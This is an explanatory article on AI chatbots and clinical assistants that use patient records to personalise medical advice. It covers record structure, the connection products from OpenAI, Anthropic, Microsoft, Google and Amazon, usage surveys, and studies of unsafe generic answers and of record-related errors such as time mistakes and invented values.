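# Using patient records to personalise AI medical advice: conditions, medicines, privacy and record errors

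## What a patient record contains and how it reaches an AI model

A patient record is the clinical information that a doctor's practice, hospital or other health service holds about a person: diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results and staff notes. Most health systems keep it on computers, so it is also called an electronic health record. AI chatbots and clinical assistants can now read these records and use them when answering questions. For example, someone who asks whether to take ibuprofen for a sore knee can get an answer that accounts for their heart failure and blood thinner, rather than the advice a chatbot without the record would give anyone.

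People were already copying test results into chatbots and asking what they meant. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all offered Americans a way to link their patient records directly.

### The parts of a record

| Part | What it holds | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem list | Current and past diagnoses, each with a code from a standard vocabulary | Doctors and other clinicians, who pick from a menu of coded terms |
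| Medicine list | Drug, dose and how often to take it | Prescribers; nurses and pharmacists add what the patient reports taking |
| Allergies | The substance and the reaction to it | Any member of staff, mostly from the patient's own account |
| Results | Blood tests, other measurements, scan reports | Laboratory systems send the numbers automatically; radiologists write the scan reports |
| Notes | Symptoms, examination, reasoning and plan, in ordinary prose | Doctors, nurses and therapists, sometimes starting from a draft by transcription software |

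Most of the record outside the notes is structured, meaning that each fact sits in a labelled field, so a simple program can list every medicine. Notes are written in prose without such fields, but they hold details that appear nowhere else, such as a dizzy spell the patient mentioned in passing or the reason a doctor stopped a drug. Much of the appeal of using language models here is that they can read this prose.

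No one person is responsible for everything in a patient's records. Someone who sees a family doctor, a hospital cardiologist and a walk-in clinic may have three records with three medicine lists, and the lists may disagree. Staff write for colleagues and, in the United States, for insurers, who pay according to diagnosis and procedure codes. Few staff write with patient readers in mind.

Health systems move records between organisations using a standard format called FHIR, which breaks a record into small items. A potassium test, for example, becomes one item with a code for the test, a value, a unit and a date. Each item is labelled by type, so software can request a patient's allergies without retrieving the rest of the record.

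### Terms for illnesses and medicines in combination

A handful of medical terms recur whenever advice has to fit a particular person. Ibuprofen can illustrate most of them.

- **Comorbidity**: an illness a person has in addition to the one they are asking about. Heart failure is a comorbidity for someone asking about an arthritic knee.
- **Polypharmacy**: taking many medicines at once, often five or more. A person on two blood pressure tablets, a statin, a blood thinner and metformin for diabetes has reached that number.
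- **Contraindication**: a condition or medicine that makes a treatment unsafe for a particular person. An active stomach ulcer is a contraindication to ibuprofen.
- **Drug–drug interaction**: one medicine changes the effect of another or adds to its harms. Ibuprofen taken with the blood thinner warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.
- **Drug–disease interaction**: a medicine worsens an illness the person already has. Ibuprofen makes the body hold on to salt and water, which can aggravate heart failure.

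These categories overlap, because a severe enough interaction of either kind is also a contraindication. A milder one may require only a lower dose or an extra blood test.

### From the record to the model's input

A language model acquires its general medical knowledge in training, when a developer uses a vast body of text to adjust billions of numbers inside the model. To personalise an answer, the product leaves those numbers unchanged and adds parts of the patient's record to the model's input alongside the question. This added information is called the context. Facts about the patient that are not in the input cannot affect the answer. The model retains nothing after a conversation ends, so if an illness from an earlier chat comes up in a later answer, the product has saved that detail and added it to the new input. Whether a company also uses conversations to train future models depends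 on its policy.

The simplest method is to give the model everything at once. This suits a short profile of age, sex, conditions and current medicines, which takes a few lines and can be sent with any question. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes a similar "Health Profile" in its health chatbot, made up of details the user has asked it to save, and gives the example of a history of migraines informing the answer to a question about a headache. Full clinical notes can run to hundreds of pages after a long illness, which makes them slow and costly to send with every question, and they may exceed the model's input limit.

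The alternative is to search the record when a question arrives. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, does this through HealthEx, a company that gathers a person's records from US providers. HealthEx collects them using FHIR and a federal exchange framework, and Claude retrieves only a specific portion, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026). It does so through the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting models to outside software. Anthropic's *HealthEx* page lists nine tools the model can call, including separate ones for medicines, lab results, allergies and conditions, and one for searching across the data.

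In the ibuprofen example, the model outputs a request for the medicine list. HealthEx's software adds the list to the context, and the model then outputs either another request or its answer. If it never requests the patient's conditions, the heart failure stays out of the context and the answer won't account for it, even if the model can answer general questions about heart failure well.

Long series of numbers, such as a month of heart-rate readings from a watch, need some calculation before an AI model interprets them. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe a Google research prototype, separate from any product, in which one component plans a statistical analysis and writes code to run it. Other components interpret the findings or coach the user. To decide what the system should handle, the team examined 1,370 real health queries and survey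 answers from 555 users, and grouped the requests into general knowledge, questions about one's own data, wellness advice and personal symptoms. A general knowledge question such as "How long is strep contagious?" hardly needs a record, but the answer to "Is a blood pressure of 137 over 83 fine?" depends a good deal on who is asking.

### Patients' chatbots and clinicians' assistants

"Medical AI with access to records" can mean two quite different arrangements. In one, a patient links a copy of their record, called a connected record, to a consumer chatbot. The patient chooses the sources and reads the answer, often alone. They know which tablets they actually take, but they may not recognise a clinical mistake.

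In the other arrangement, a hospital or practice connects its own record system to an assistant for its staff. The clinician reading the output has the patient's chart and the training to question what the assistant says, but may not know what the patient takes at home. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers hospitals and insurers but not most consumer chatbots.

### Connecting a record to ChatGPT

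OpenAI opened the first version of ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not take part, and medical records worked only in the United States. To connect their records, users went to a separate Health area of ChatGPT and signed in to the online portal of each provider they wanted to link. The records were supplied by b.well, a company that runs a US health data network. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* lists lab results, visit summaries and clinical history among their contents. A user could then type "How's my cholesterol trending?" and get a reply that drew on their own results and could cite the record. ChatGPT could use details from ordinary chats in the Health area, but it did not carry information from there back into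 ordinary chats.

That wall did not suit the way people talk about their health. Among those with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the Health area, OpenAI found. A person looking for recipes wants the chatbot to allow for a food allergy and has no reason to move somewhere else first. So when OpenAI began its general US launch on 23 July 2026, it let the connected record inform any conversation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the process, which is open to logged-in adults on free and paid plans:

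1. The user opens Health from the sidebar and picks what to link: Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, One Medical (Amazon's chain of primary-care clinics) or Function Health, which arranges lab tests.
2. ChatGPT copies the data across, which may take a few minutes.
3. The user looks through the conditions and medicines, removes any that no longer apply and adds what is missing, including family history.
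4. The user asks a question in any chat. Typing "@Health" calls for the record explicitly.
5. A prompt appears, asking whether ChatGPT may use the health data once or always.
6. If the user agrees, relevant details enter the context and the model writes its reply. The user can then correct anything out of date and ask again.

At the third step, the patient has to do a job that clinicians find hard, and OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it. Choosing "always" at the fifth step turns off later prompts, so the model can then use a dietary restriction from the record to answer a question about restaurants without further warning. The model available also depends on the subscription. At the July launch, paying users had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI presented as its strongest model for health, while people on the free plan had GPT-5.5 Instant.

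### What the other companies offer

A few intermediaries supply many of the records that reach AI chatbots. HealthEx serves both Claude and Copilot Health, and its network includes more than 50,000 US provider organisations, though Microsoft cautions that some providers are missing. Google's app gets its records from b.well, according to a listing by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. If a hospital is outside one of these networks, its records may therefore be unavailable to more than one chatbot.

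Anthropic lets US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans connect their medical records to Claude, which can then summarise their history, explain a test result or draft questions for an appointment. Copilot Health is in preview for US adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium. It reads connected records during conversations and to generate suggestions on the home page, but Microsoft does not store the records in Copilot Health. OpenAI keeps a synced copy, which it deletes within 30 days after the user disconnects the source.

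Google turned its Fitbit app into the Google Health app in May 2026. Google's *A new era for your health and wellness* (2026) also announced the public release of an AI Health Coach, which costs $9.99 a month or $99 a year. US users can sync their medical records, and Google says it plans to extend this to other countries. Subscribers choose whether the coach may use the records in conversation, as Google's *Sync your medical records with the Fitbit app* described during the preview. They cannot edit a synced record in the app, and Google directs anyone who spots an error to their healthcare provider. ChatGPT's review step is quicker because the user can remove an outdated condition directly, but the mistake remains in the hospital's own system.

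Amazon's Health AI began inside the One Medical app. In March 2026 Amazon opened it to customers of its main US shop, as The Next Web's *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026) reported. With the user's permission, it obtains records through the Health Information Exchange, a nationwide system for sharing patient data. In Amazon's example, when a patient with asthma develops a cough in flu season, the assistant reviews the diagnosis, current medicines and past flare-ups, then asks follow-up questions to tell a routine cough from something more serious. It can also use relevant Amazon purchases such as vitamins, which a doctor's medicine list often omits. It can connect the user to a One Medical clinician by message or video, which makes it more like a health service than the other consumer products are.

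### Assistants for health organisations

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced a connection between ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for health organisations, and Epic, a record system that many US hospitals use. Clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, or whether the patient's medicines have changed, and ChatGPT's summary cites the supporting chart entries. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that clinicians can use the connection inside ChatGPT or, in supported deployments, inside the record system itself. An organisation's administrator has to switch the connection on, and clinicians with individual accounts cannot use it.

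In OpenAI's own evaluation of the assistant, physicians assessed it on 27 clinical uses, including medication review and handover summaries, and rated 99.1% of responses safe across 4,363 ratings. The announcement does not describe what was wrong with the remaining 0.9%, which could be anything from a vague warning to a dangerous dose. UCSF Health, a pilot partner, was still checking with frontline teams how well the connection worked in practice.

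In November OpenAI added agents that operate other healthcare software, according to its announcement *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Anthropic's counterpart for organisations, Claude for Healthcare, can compare a patient's record with an insurer's criteria before the insurer approves a treatment.

### How many people use them

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. About a third (32%) had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 41% of that group had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. The people who had uploaded information made up 13% of all adults and 19% of those under 30. The 41% figure is based on 458 respondents and has a margin of error of six percentage points either way. It includes anyone who had uploaded any medical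 information, from a single cholesterol result to years of notes.

A larger survey in June found a similar level of use. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of 3,488 US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and that 20% do so to help understand lab results. Pew asked about any use and KFF about the past year, so the two-point difference doesn't show that use grew. Among Pew's health users, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable.

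The companies' own totals are far bigger. OpenAI said that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health in January 2026, and over 300 million in July. Microsoft reported more than 50 million consumer health questions a day across its products, according to Fortune (2026). These totals measure interest in health questions, most of which can be answered without a patient record.

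Linking a record looked much rarer in an online survey by AARP, the US organisation for older people. Among adults over 50 who use AI, 11% had shared health documents with an AI tool and 4% had connected their medical records or wellness apps, though 21% thought they were likely to in future.

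## When a general answer is unsafe for the person asking

Chatbots usually answer a health question as if an average adult had asked it, so an answer that is right for most readers can still harm some of them. When asked how to lower blood pressure quickly, Google's Gemini suggested eating more potassium-rich fruit, vegetables and legumes, which is ordinary advice for high blood pressure. But damaged kidneys clear potassium slowly, and too much of it in the blood can cause cardiac arrest, so the advice is unsafe for people with chronic kidney disease. It is also unsafe for people taking certain medicines, including some that doctors prescribe for blood pressure and heart failure.

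Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected this answer for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. In late 2024, they put 222 common questions to four chatbots, with no details about the patient. Physicians judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, the lowest share, and 13.5% of GPT-4o's, the highest. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient, which physicians marked only where it made the answer worse. A single physician judged each answer, and companies have since replaced all four models.

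An existing illness can also turn a minor symptom into an emergency. Vomiting after a suspect meal usually calls for rest and small sips of water. But in someone who takes insulin for diabetes and has skipped a dose, it may be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis. In this condition, a lack of insulin causes acids to build up in the blood, which can be fatal without hospital treatment.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tried this case on three models in July 2026. The opening message mentioned only vomiting and possible food poisoning. All three first replies gave home-care advice, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. When told to ask about urgency before advising, the models held back the advice, but only one asked about illnesses or medicines straight away. The experiment was small, with four invented cases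 and one run for each model and set of instructions.

An illness can also change the balance of benefit and risk. A plan for gradual weight loss can help an adult who is overweight. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) considers the same plan for an invented 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She has nothing to gain from losing weight, and the instructions to weigh herself every week and measure her waist could trigger a relapse. The model's answer advised anyone with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but only at the end, after full instructions for eating less.

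In each of these cases, one line of a patient record would have given a reason to change the advice.

### Why people leave out the facts that matter

Users could supply that line themselves, but they often don't. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a scenario describing a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, then decided what kind of care the patient needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

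When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, a worse result than the control group's. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

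As Bean and colleagues point out, patients may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them. Patients may also not know which of their existing illnesses and medicines matter. In another case from Hua and colleagues, a patient attributes a sore leg to a pulled muscle. The patient has been on a long journey and uses hormonal contraception, both of which raise the risk of a blood clot. A patient could easily leave contraception out of a message about a sore leg, but it would probably be on the medicine list. All three models' first replies gave advice for a muscle strain.

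Participants in the UK study acted out a scenario with the medical history in front of them. Someone with a real illness might be more likely to mention their history, or might have lived with a condition so long that it no longer seems worth mentioning. Missing facts explain only part of the poor result. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, yet participants often left it out of their final answers, and a connected record would not help with that. In *AI in primary care*, a commentary on the study, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of communication between people and models as well as one of knowledge.

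Those models date from 2024, but newer ones can miss a patient's history too. In a simulated conversation from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra advised a caregiver to confirm a treatment plan that day with the child's paediatrician or pharmacist, but several details of the child's history never came up. In the matching conversation, a more forthcoming simulated caregiver volunteered an earlier parasitic disease and a history of allergy. The two conversations illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

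### Real conversations from four countries

Real conversations, unlike invented cases, can show how often advice fails to fit the person who asked for it. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. They identified 15,555 conversations about health among 202,590.

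Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a language model used in place of a human expert, scored the safety of each health reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The score was meant to reflect the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the reply included adequate warnings. Each conversation was given the score of its worst reply, and the researchers counted 3 or below as high-risk. By this measure, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

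For this first round of scoring, the rater saw only the last few exchanges of the conversation. For the second round, another model built user profiles by extracting lasting facts from each user's earlier conversations, such as illnesses, habits, state of mind and family circumstances. Profiles were available for 5,657 of the health conversations, from 427 users. The rater scored these conversations again using the profiles, judging whether each reply was safe for that particular person.

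| Country | Conversations scored both ways | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile | Share of "safe" conversations that became high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 26.1% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% | 26.3% |

When raters saw the user's profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, although the replies were the same. About one in four conversations first rated safe became high-risk. Some fell only from 4 to 3, just enough to count as high-risk, but 12.5% to 14.9% of all conversations lost three points or more. A profile could also change a rating from high-risk to safe, for example by showing that the user did not face the hazard the rater had assumed. That happened in only 5.6% to 9.9% of the conversations first rated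 high-risk.

The share of conversations rated high-risk rose most for fitness and lifestyle advice, from 28% to 38% without profiles to 55% to 68% with them. These conversations were among the safest in the sample without profiles, but with profiles they were high-risk at least as often as questions about symptoms. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises, which work several muscle groups at once, to an Indian user who wanted to tone muscles. The rater first gave the conversation a 6, noting a minor risk of injury from poor form. It lowered the score to 1 after seeing in the profile that the user had had surgery on the small intestine, because straining could cause a hernia or an internal tear. The high-risk share rose less for questions about symptoms because the rater had already marked down many of those replies without a profile.

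Conversations about emotional wellbeing had the next-largest rise. In one from Brazil, ChatGPT encouraged a user to grow closer to a relative who had abused them in childhood, according to the user's earlier chats. After adjustment for topic and first score, conversations with users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk group as those with users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to what older users had disclosed, including more chronic conditions and medicines.

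### The same answers, rated for different people

Kempermann and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment. They recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to write profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as chronic illness, low income and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered general questions about health and money without any personal details. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer both with and without seeing a client profile.

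Without a profile, the health answers scored about 5 out of 7, which the scale defines as safe. The same answers scored just above 5 for people of low vulnerability, between 4.0 and 4.5 for those of medium vulnerability, and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for those of high vulnerability. An answer can therefore look safe on average because it suits people with few problems.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it seems. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella took their scoring scale and most of their rater's instructions from the earlier experiment, so a flaw in that method would affect both studies.

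### How far to trust the ratings

Neither team observed anyone's health. A high-risk score means that an AI model judged the advice dangerous, but the user may have ignored it or followed it without coming to harm. Human checking was also limited. In the donated-conversation study, one author read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, but those had been scored in the round without profiles. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare their rater with experts.

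A rater with a profile may also look harder for hazards. Before scoring, it had to consider what extra risks or barriers the person's age, habits, illnesses, family and finances created. The instructions also let it subtract a point for a highly vulnerable user or add one for a user with few vulnerabilities.

Instructions of this kind can make AI raters harsher without making them more accurate. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three AI raters could tell when a medical answer had left out something important for safety. The raters scored a complete answer above an incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When given worked examples and told to search for missing information, they flagged more answers but were no better at picking out those with important omissions. Between 50% and 81% of their false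 alarms concerned gaps that were not essential. The raters were less capable models than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and had no user profiles, so their error rates may not apply here.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella anticipated the objection that their instructions had produced the result. The rater scored likelihood of harm, severity and warnings separately, using the same definitions in both rounds, and all three scores moved towards greater risk. Likelihood moved most, by 0.55 to 0.73 points. The optional one-point deduction is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the rater may still have been primed to find hazards, because it had read the profile before scoring all three.

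The low-vulnerability profiles in the earlier experiment are better evidence on this point. The rater also received a profile and similar instructions there, but the health scores did not fall, so a profile seems to lower the score only when it contains problems. It is harder to say how far the score should fall. For the user who had intestinal surgery, a score of 1 may be too harsh, because the rater's published summary gives no date for the operation. Heavy lifting is risky in the weeks after abdominal surgery, but many people return to it once they have healed.

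The profiles also differ from patient records. They came from what users typed, so they could include debts and family conflict but lack a prescription the user hadn't mentioned. A patient record would usually show kidney disease but might well omit childhood abuse. Only 46% to 64% of the 15,555 health conversations were about the user's own health. When a parent asks about a child, the parent's own illnesses may be irrelevant.

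For these reasons, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The one-in-four figure can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users because the donors were paid crowdworkers, and the conversations with profiles were riskier than average even before the rater saw the profiles. The donated chats also end before the general launch of health records in ChatGPT. Newer models had not clearly reduced the risk by then. The high-risk share without profiles rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria.

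### When the model already has the facts

The studies so far show that advice did not fit the person, but not that adding a patient record fixes the problem. Testing that requires experiments that compare answers given with and without the record. There are already signs that supplying facts is only part of the solution.

Kempermann and colleagues repeated their test after adding one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. They chose the facts either by how relevant professionals thought them to safe advice or by how likely regular chatbot users said they would be to disclose them. Which method they used made no significant difference. For health topics, the two methods shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. So users know in principle what to mention, but the UK participants often left out important details when they had to write the messages themselves.

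Scores for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4 with the added facts. For Claude Sonnet 4's health answers, the gap between scores with and without the profile shrank from 2.2 points to 1.4 when the question included the five most relevant facts. The remaining gap could be due to the other nine items in the profile, or to advice that still took too little account of the five. It could also be partly because the rater was told that the AI did not know the user's background. The researchers report using the same method for the second experiment, even though the AI had then been given some of that background.

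In the donated conversations, too, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the user had already disclosed the ulcer, the surgery or the suicidal thoughts in most of the high-risk cases they examined, either in the same conversation or an earlier one. They argue that ChatGPT used such details to adjust its tone and content but did not add the warnings or referrals the user needed.

Another possible explanation, for facts from earlier conversations, is that ChatGPT did not put them back into the context. The researchers do not report how often this happened. A connected record would help if the model never received the fact, but not if the model had the fact and gave the same advice anyway. The researchers propose checking replies against a stored profile, and acknowledge that this means keeping more sensitive information about users.

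An earlier benchmark, U-SafeBench, put the user's profile in the input, so there was no doubt that the model had received it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) paired 157 profiles with requests that would be harmless from most people. In one example, a user with alcohol use disorder asks to buy beer. The 18 models tested refused an average of 18.6% of requests, and only 10.3% where the danger was to physical health. The benchmark counts only refusal as safe, so it gives no credit for a helpful answer with the right warning, and the models are now old.

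The researchers also tried a two-step method in which the model first listed what it should avoid for this person and then answered. The average refusal rate for 15 of the models rose from 21.3% to 28.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already the best of them, improved from 63.8% to 83.5%, but four models did worse.

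## Whether giving the model the record improves its advice

The unsafe replies that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected give a reason to add a patient record. In May 2026, Sayres, Chen and colleagues at Google published a large test of whether doing so helps, *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*. They paired 2,257 health questions with the real records of 1,945 American patients, after names and other identifying details had been removed. Gemini 3 Flash answered each question three times, once with no record, once with a short profile, and once with the patient's full clinical notes.

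### How Google set up the comparison

Roughly 880 of the questions were web searches, such as "Is snoring unhealthy?", averaging seven words. About 520 came from templates based on conversations with Google's Gemini app. A typical template was a question about whether it was safe to take a certain medicine with a certain condition, and a language model filled in the blanks from the record. Patients had asked the other 850 or so by phone. The team extracted these from nurses' notes of the calls and put them back into the first person.

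Only the phone questions came from the person whose record the model saw. The team cut these records off at the date of the call so the model could not use later entries. For the web searches, the team used the same Gemini model that wrote the answers to assess whether the patient could plausibly have typed the question, and discarded unlikely pairs of patient and question. The experiment therefore covers questions to which a record is likely to be relevant. Sayres and colleagues caution that the results do not extend to other uses, such as a question about a relative.

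The short profile averaged 269 words and listed age, sex, race, diagnoses and current medicines. The full notes averaged 12,921 words, and the longest set ran to 77,151. The patients were 49 years old on average and had about eight chronic conditions each.

An AI rater scored all the answers, and clinicians in the United States and the United Kingdom scored the answers to 95 of the questions. The AI rater and the clinicians had access to the patient's full record, even when judging an answer the model had written without it. Scores ran from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

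| Average score for the same 95 questions | Rater | No record | Short profile | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Clinicians | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness | AI rater | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Clear next steps | Clinicians | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Clear next steps | AI rater | 0.26 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Freedom from harm | Clinicians | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Freedom from harm | AI rater | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
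| Agreement with medical consensus | Clinicians | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Agreement with medical consensus | AI rater | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

### More helpful answers

Clinicians rated the answers considerably more helpful when the model had a patient's record. They chose from five labels, ranging from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". If those labels are evenly spaced, the average rating rose from a little above "moderately helpful" without a record to about "very helpful" with one. Ratings improved for web searches, chatbot questions and phone questions.

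One question was about the clinical significance of tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. Without a record, the model listed general causes such as stress, anaemia, an overactive thyroid and heart rhythm problems, and its answer was rated "slightly helpful". The paired record belonged to a 16-year-old girl who had chronic fatigue and was losing weight without trying. With her full notes, the model linked the fast heartbeat to those symptoms, explained which blood tests her doctor had ordered and why, and named the symptoms that should prompt a call to the clinic. This answer was rated "extremely helpful".

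The full notes were nearly fifty times as long as the short profile, but clinicians did not find the answers based on them any more helpful. For the 22 web searches in the clinicians' sample, the average rating was lower with the full notes (0.23) than with the profile (0.48), although a gap of that size could be due to chance. The AI rater, however, preferred the answers based on the full notes.

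Other recent experiments give reason to doubt that more history is always better. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), models generally reasoned better about a patient when given a selection of the history than when given far more of it. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), health assistants that save details from earlier conversations performed worse as similar entries and irrelevant material accumulated.

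### Why the scores favour the record

The raters could see the patient's record, which put answers written without it at a disadvantage. A clinician who has just read about a girl's weight loss will mark down an answer that ignores it, even if that answer would satisfy most people who ask about tachycardia. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that the answers written without a record may have scored lower than they would in an ordinary evaluation.

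There is still a good argument for showing raters the record. The previous section's examples, such as potassium-rich food for someone with kidney disease, look harmless until the rater knows who is asking. But a rater may also reward an answer for mentioning the record when the advice itself is no better. Much of the praised tachycardia answer restated what the girl's doctor had already written in the notes. That might be very useful to a patient who hadn't understood the plan, but would add little for one who had.

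When the model had a record, it was also told to answer directly, explain the clinical reasoning, consider alternative diagnoses and write with empathy. Without a record, it received only the question. The team found that fuller instructions brought only modest improvements, but the difference in instructions may still account for part of the measured gain.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) suggests that a chatbot's instructions can affect this kind of score. Researchers offered three chatbots to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. One had minimal instructions, and the other two followed a structured process for preparing for a doctor's visit. Independent clinicians judged the structured conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health context. Safety was similarly high in all three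 groups. The study compared ways of running the conversation, so it can't show how much a record adds.

The phone questions are the most convincing part of Google's experiment because each question and record belonged to the same person. On the 46 questions that clinicians scored, average helpfulness rose from 0.22 without a record to 0.60 with a short profile and 0.62 with full notes. The raters' knowledge and the extra instructions could have inflated that rise, but they probably don't explain all of it.

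### Clinicians and the AI rater disagree about safety

The results for safety are weaker. Clinicians' average score for freedom from harm rose with a record, but the difference was not statistically significant for either the short profile or the full notes. Agreement with medical consensus, which already scored above 0.9, did not change significantly either. On a narrower measure, clinicians rated harm as less likely from answers written with full notes than from those written without a record, with scores of 0.90 and 0.77 respectively. That was one significant result among several safety comparisons, so it is only tentative evidence of a benefit.

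With 95 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The AI rater scored answers to all 2,257 questions and found significant gains in both safety and accuracy, but it seems to have been too lenient. It gave the full-notes answers in the clinicians' sample a perfect average of 1.00 for freedom from harm, whereas the clinicians gave them 0.82. Its scores therefore can't establish that the answers were safe.

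The clinicians' comments explain why a record might improve some answers and make others worse. Without one, the model's answers missed a history of sleep apnoea, heart valve problems that might call for antibiotics, and blood loss that needed prompt care. With one, some answers focused too narrowly on the diagnoses already in the record. An answer about treating skin redness covered only hand dermatitis, lymphoedema (swelling caused by poor drainage of fluid) and allergic reactions, all of which came from the patient's short profile. A clinician flagged it as potentially harmful because it left out other causes and did not clearly tell the patient to see a doctor.

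In another case, a patient asked the model about symptoms that might be bronchitis. The answer correctly mentioned the patient's history of blood clots and use of the combined contraceptive pill, and recommended an appointment in person. But this type of pill raises the risk of clots, and the clinicians thought the answer should have pointed out the danger of someone with that history taking it.

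### Errors that come with the record

Giving a model the patient's record creates new ways for it to go wrong, such as misreading the record. Sayres and colleagues had the AI rater check the answers written using a short profile or full notes against a list of such errors.

Errors about time were the most common. The team reports them in 2.8% of answers written with a short profile and 5.7% of those written with full notes. It also gives counts of 69 and 162, which would be 3.1% and 7.2% of 2,257 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Either way, full notes at least doubled the rate of these errors. If 5.7% is right, someone who asked one such question a week with full notes would get about three answers a year with an error about time.

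Some answers treated discontinued medicines as current, relied on old test results when newer ones were available, or miscalculated how far along a pregnancy was. One patient asked about a laboratory culture taken in November, and the model linked it to an abscess and a course of antibiotics from August, which would have finished long before. Another asked for instructions after a skin biopsy, and the model interpreted this as a biopsy from three years earlier, though the record showed several visits since then.

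Invented or misattributed facts appeared in about 2% to 3% of answers. Some answers contained made-up blood pressure readings, laboratory values or symptoms. Others attributed to the patient an illness that the record listed under family history. In one case, the model retrieved the right dose and number of doses a day but multiplied them incorrectly, so the daily total was too high.

Full notes did not make the model invent information more often overall, and for phone questions the rate was lower with full notes (1.8%) than with a short profile (3.3%). When a patient asked about mammogram results, the model correctly said they were missing if it had the full notes, but made some up if it had the short profile, which had no place for them.

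The model also sometimes failed to point out errors in the records, such as examinations that contradicted the reported symptoms or physically impossible changes in height or weight. It left contradictions unmentioned in 0.9% to 3.2% of answers with full notes, depending on the type of question, and in 0.5% to 1.4% with a short profile. Part of that difference may be because longer records contain more contradictions to miss.

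The AI rater found that 15 answers written with full notes, under 1% of the total, failed to allow for an illness, medicine or allergy in the record. The true number may be higher, because the AI rater was lenient on harm. These faults are among the rarest but most dangerous, and they are the ones a record is supposed to prevent. Answers written without a record were not rated on the same checklist, so the experiment can't show how many such mistakes the record prevented.

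### Letting the model correct itself

The team then tested whether software could repair these faults automatically:

1. The AI rater checked each answer against the list of record-related faults.
2. If it found any, it passed the answer to another AI component, called a critic.
3. The critic rewrote the answer.
4. The AI rater checked the new version.

| Fault in answers written with full notes | Before | After |
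|---|---|---|
| Time error | 162 | 4 |
| Missed contradiction | 66 | 10 |
| Invented or misattributed fact | 57 | 23 |
| Missed gap in the data | 23 | 6 |
| Illness, medicine or allergy ignored | 15 | 4 |
| Wrong level of urgency | 4 | 3 |

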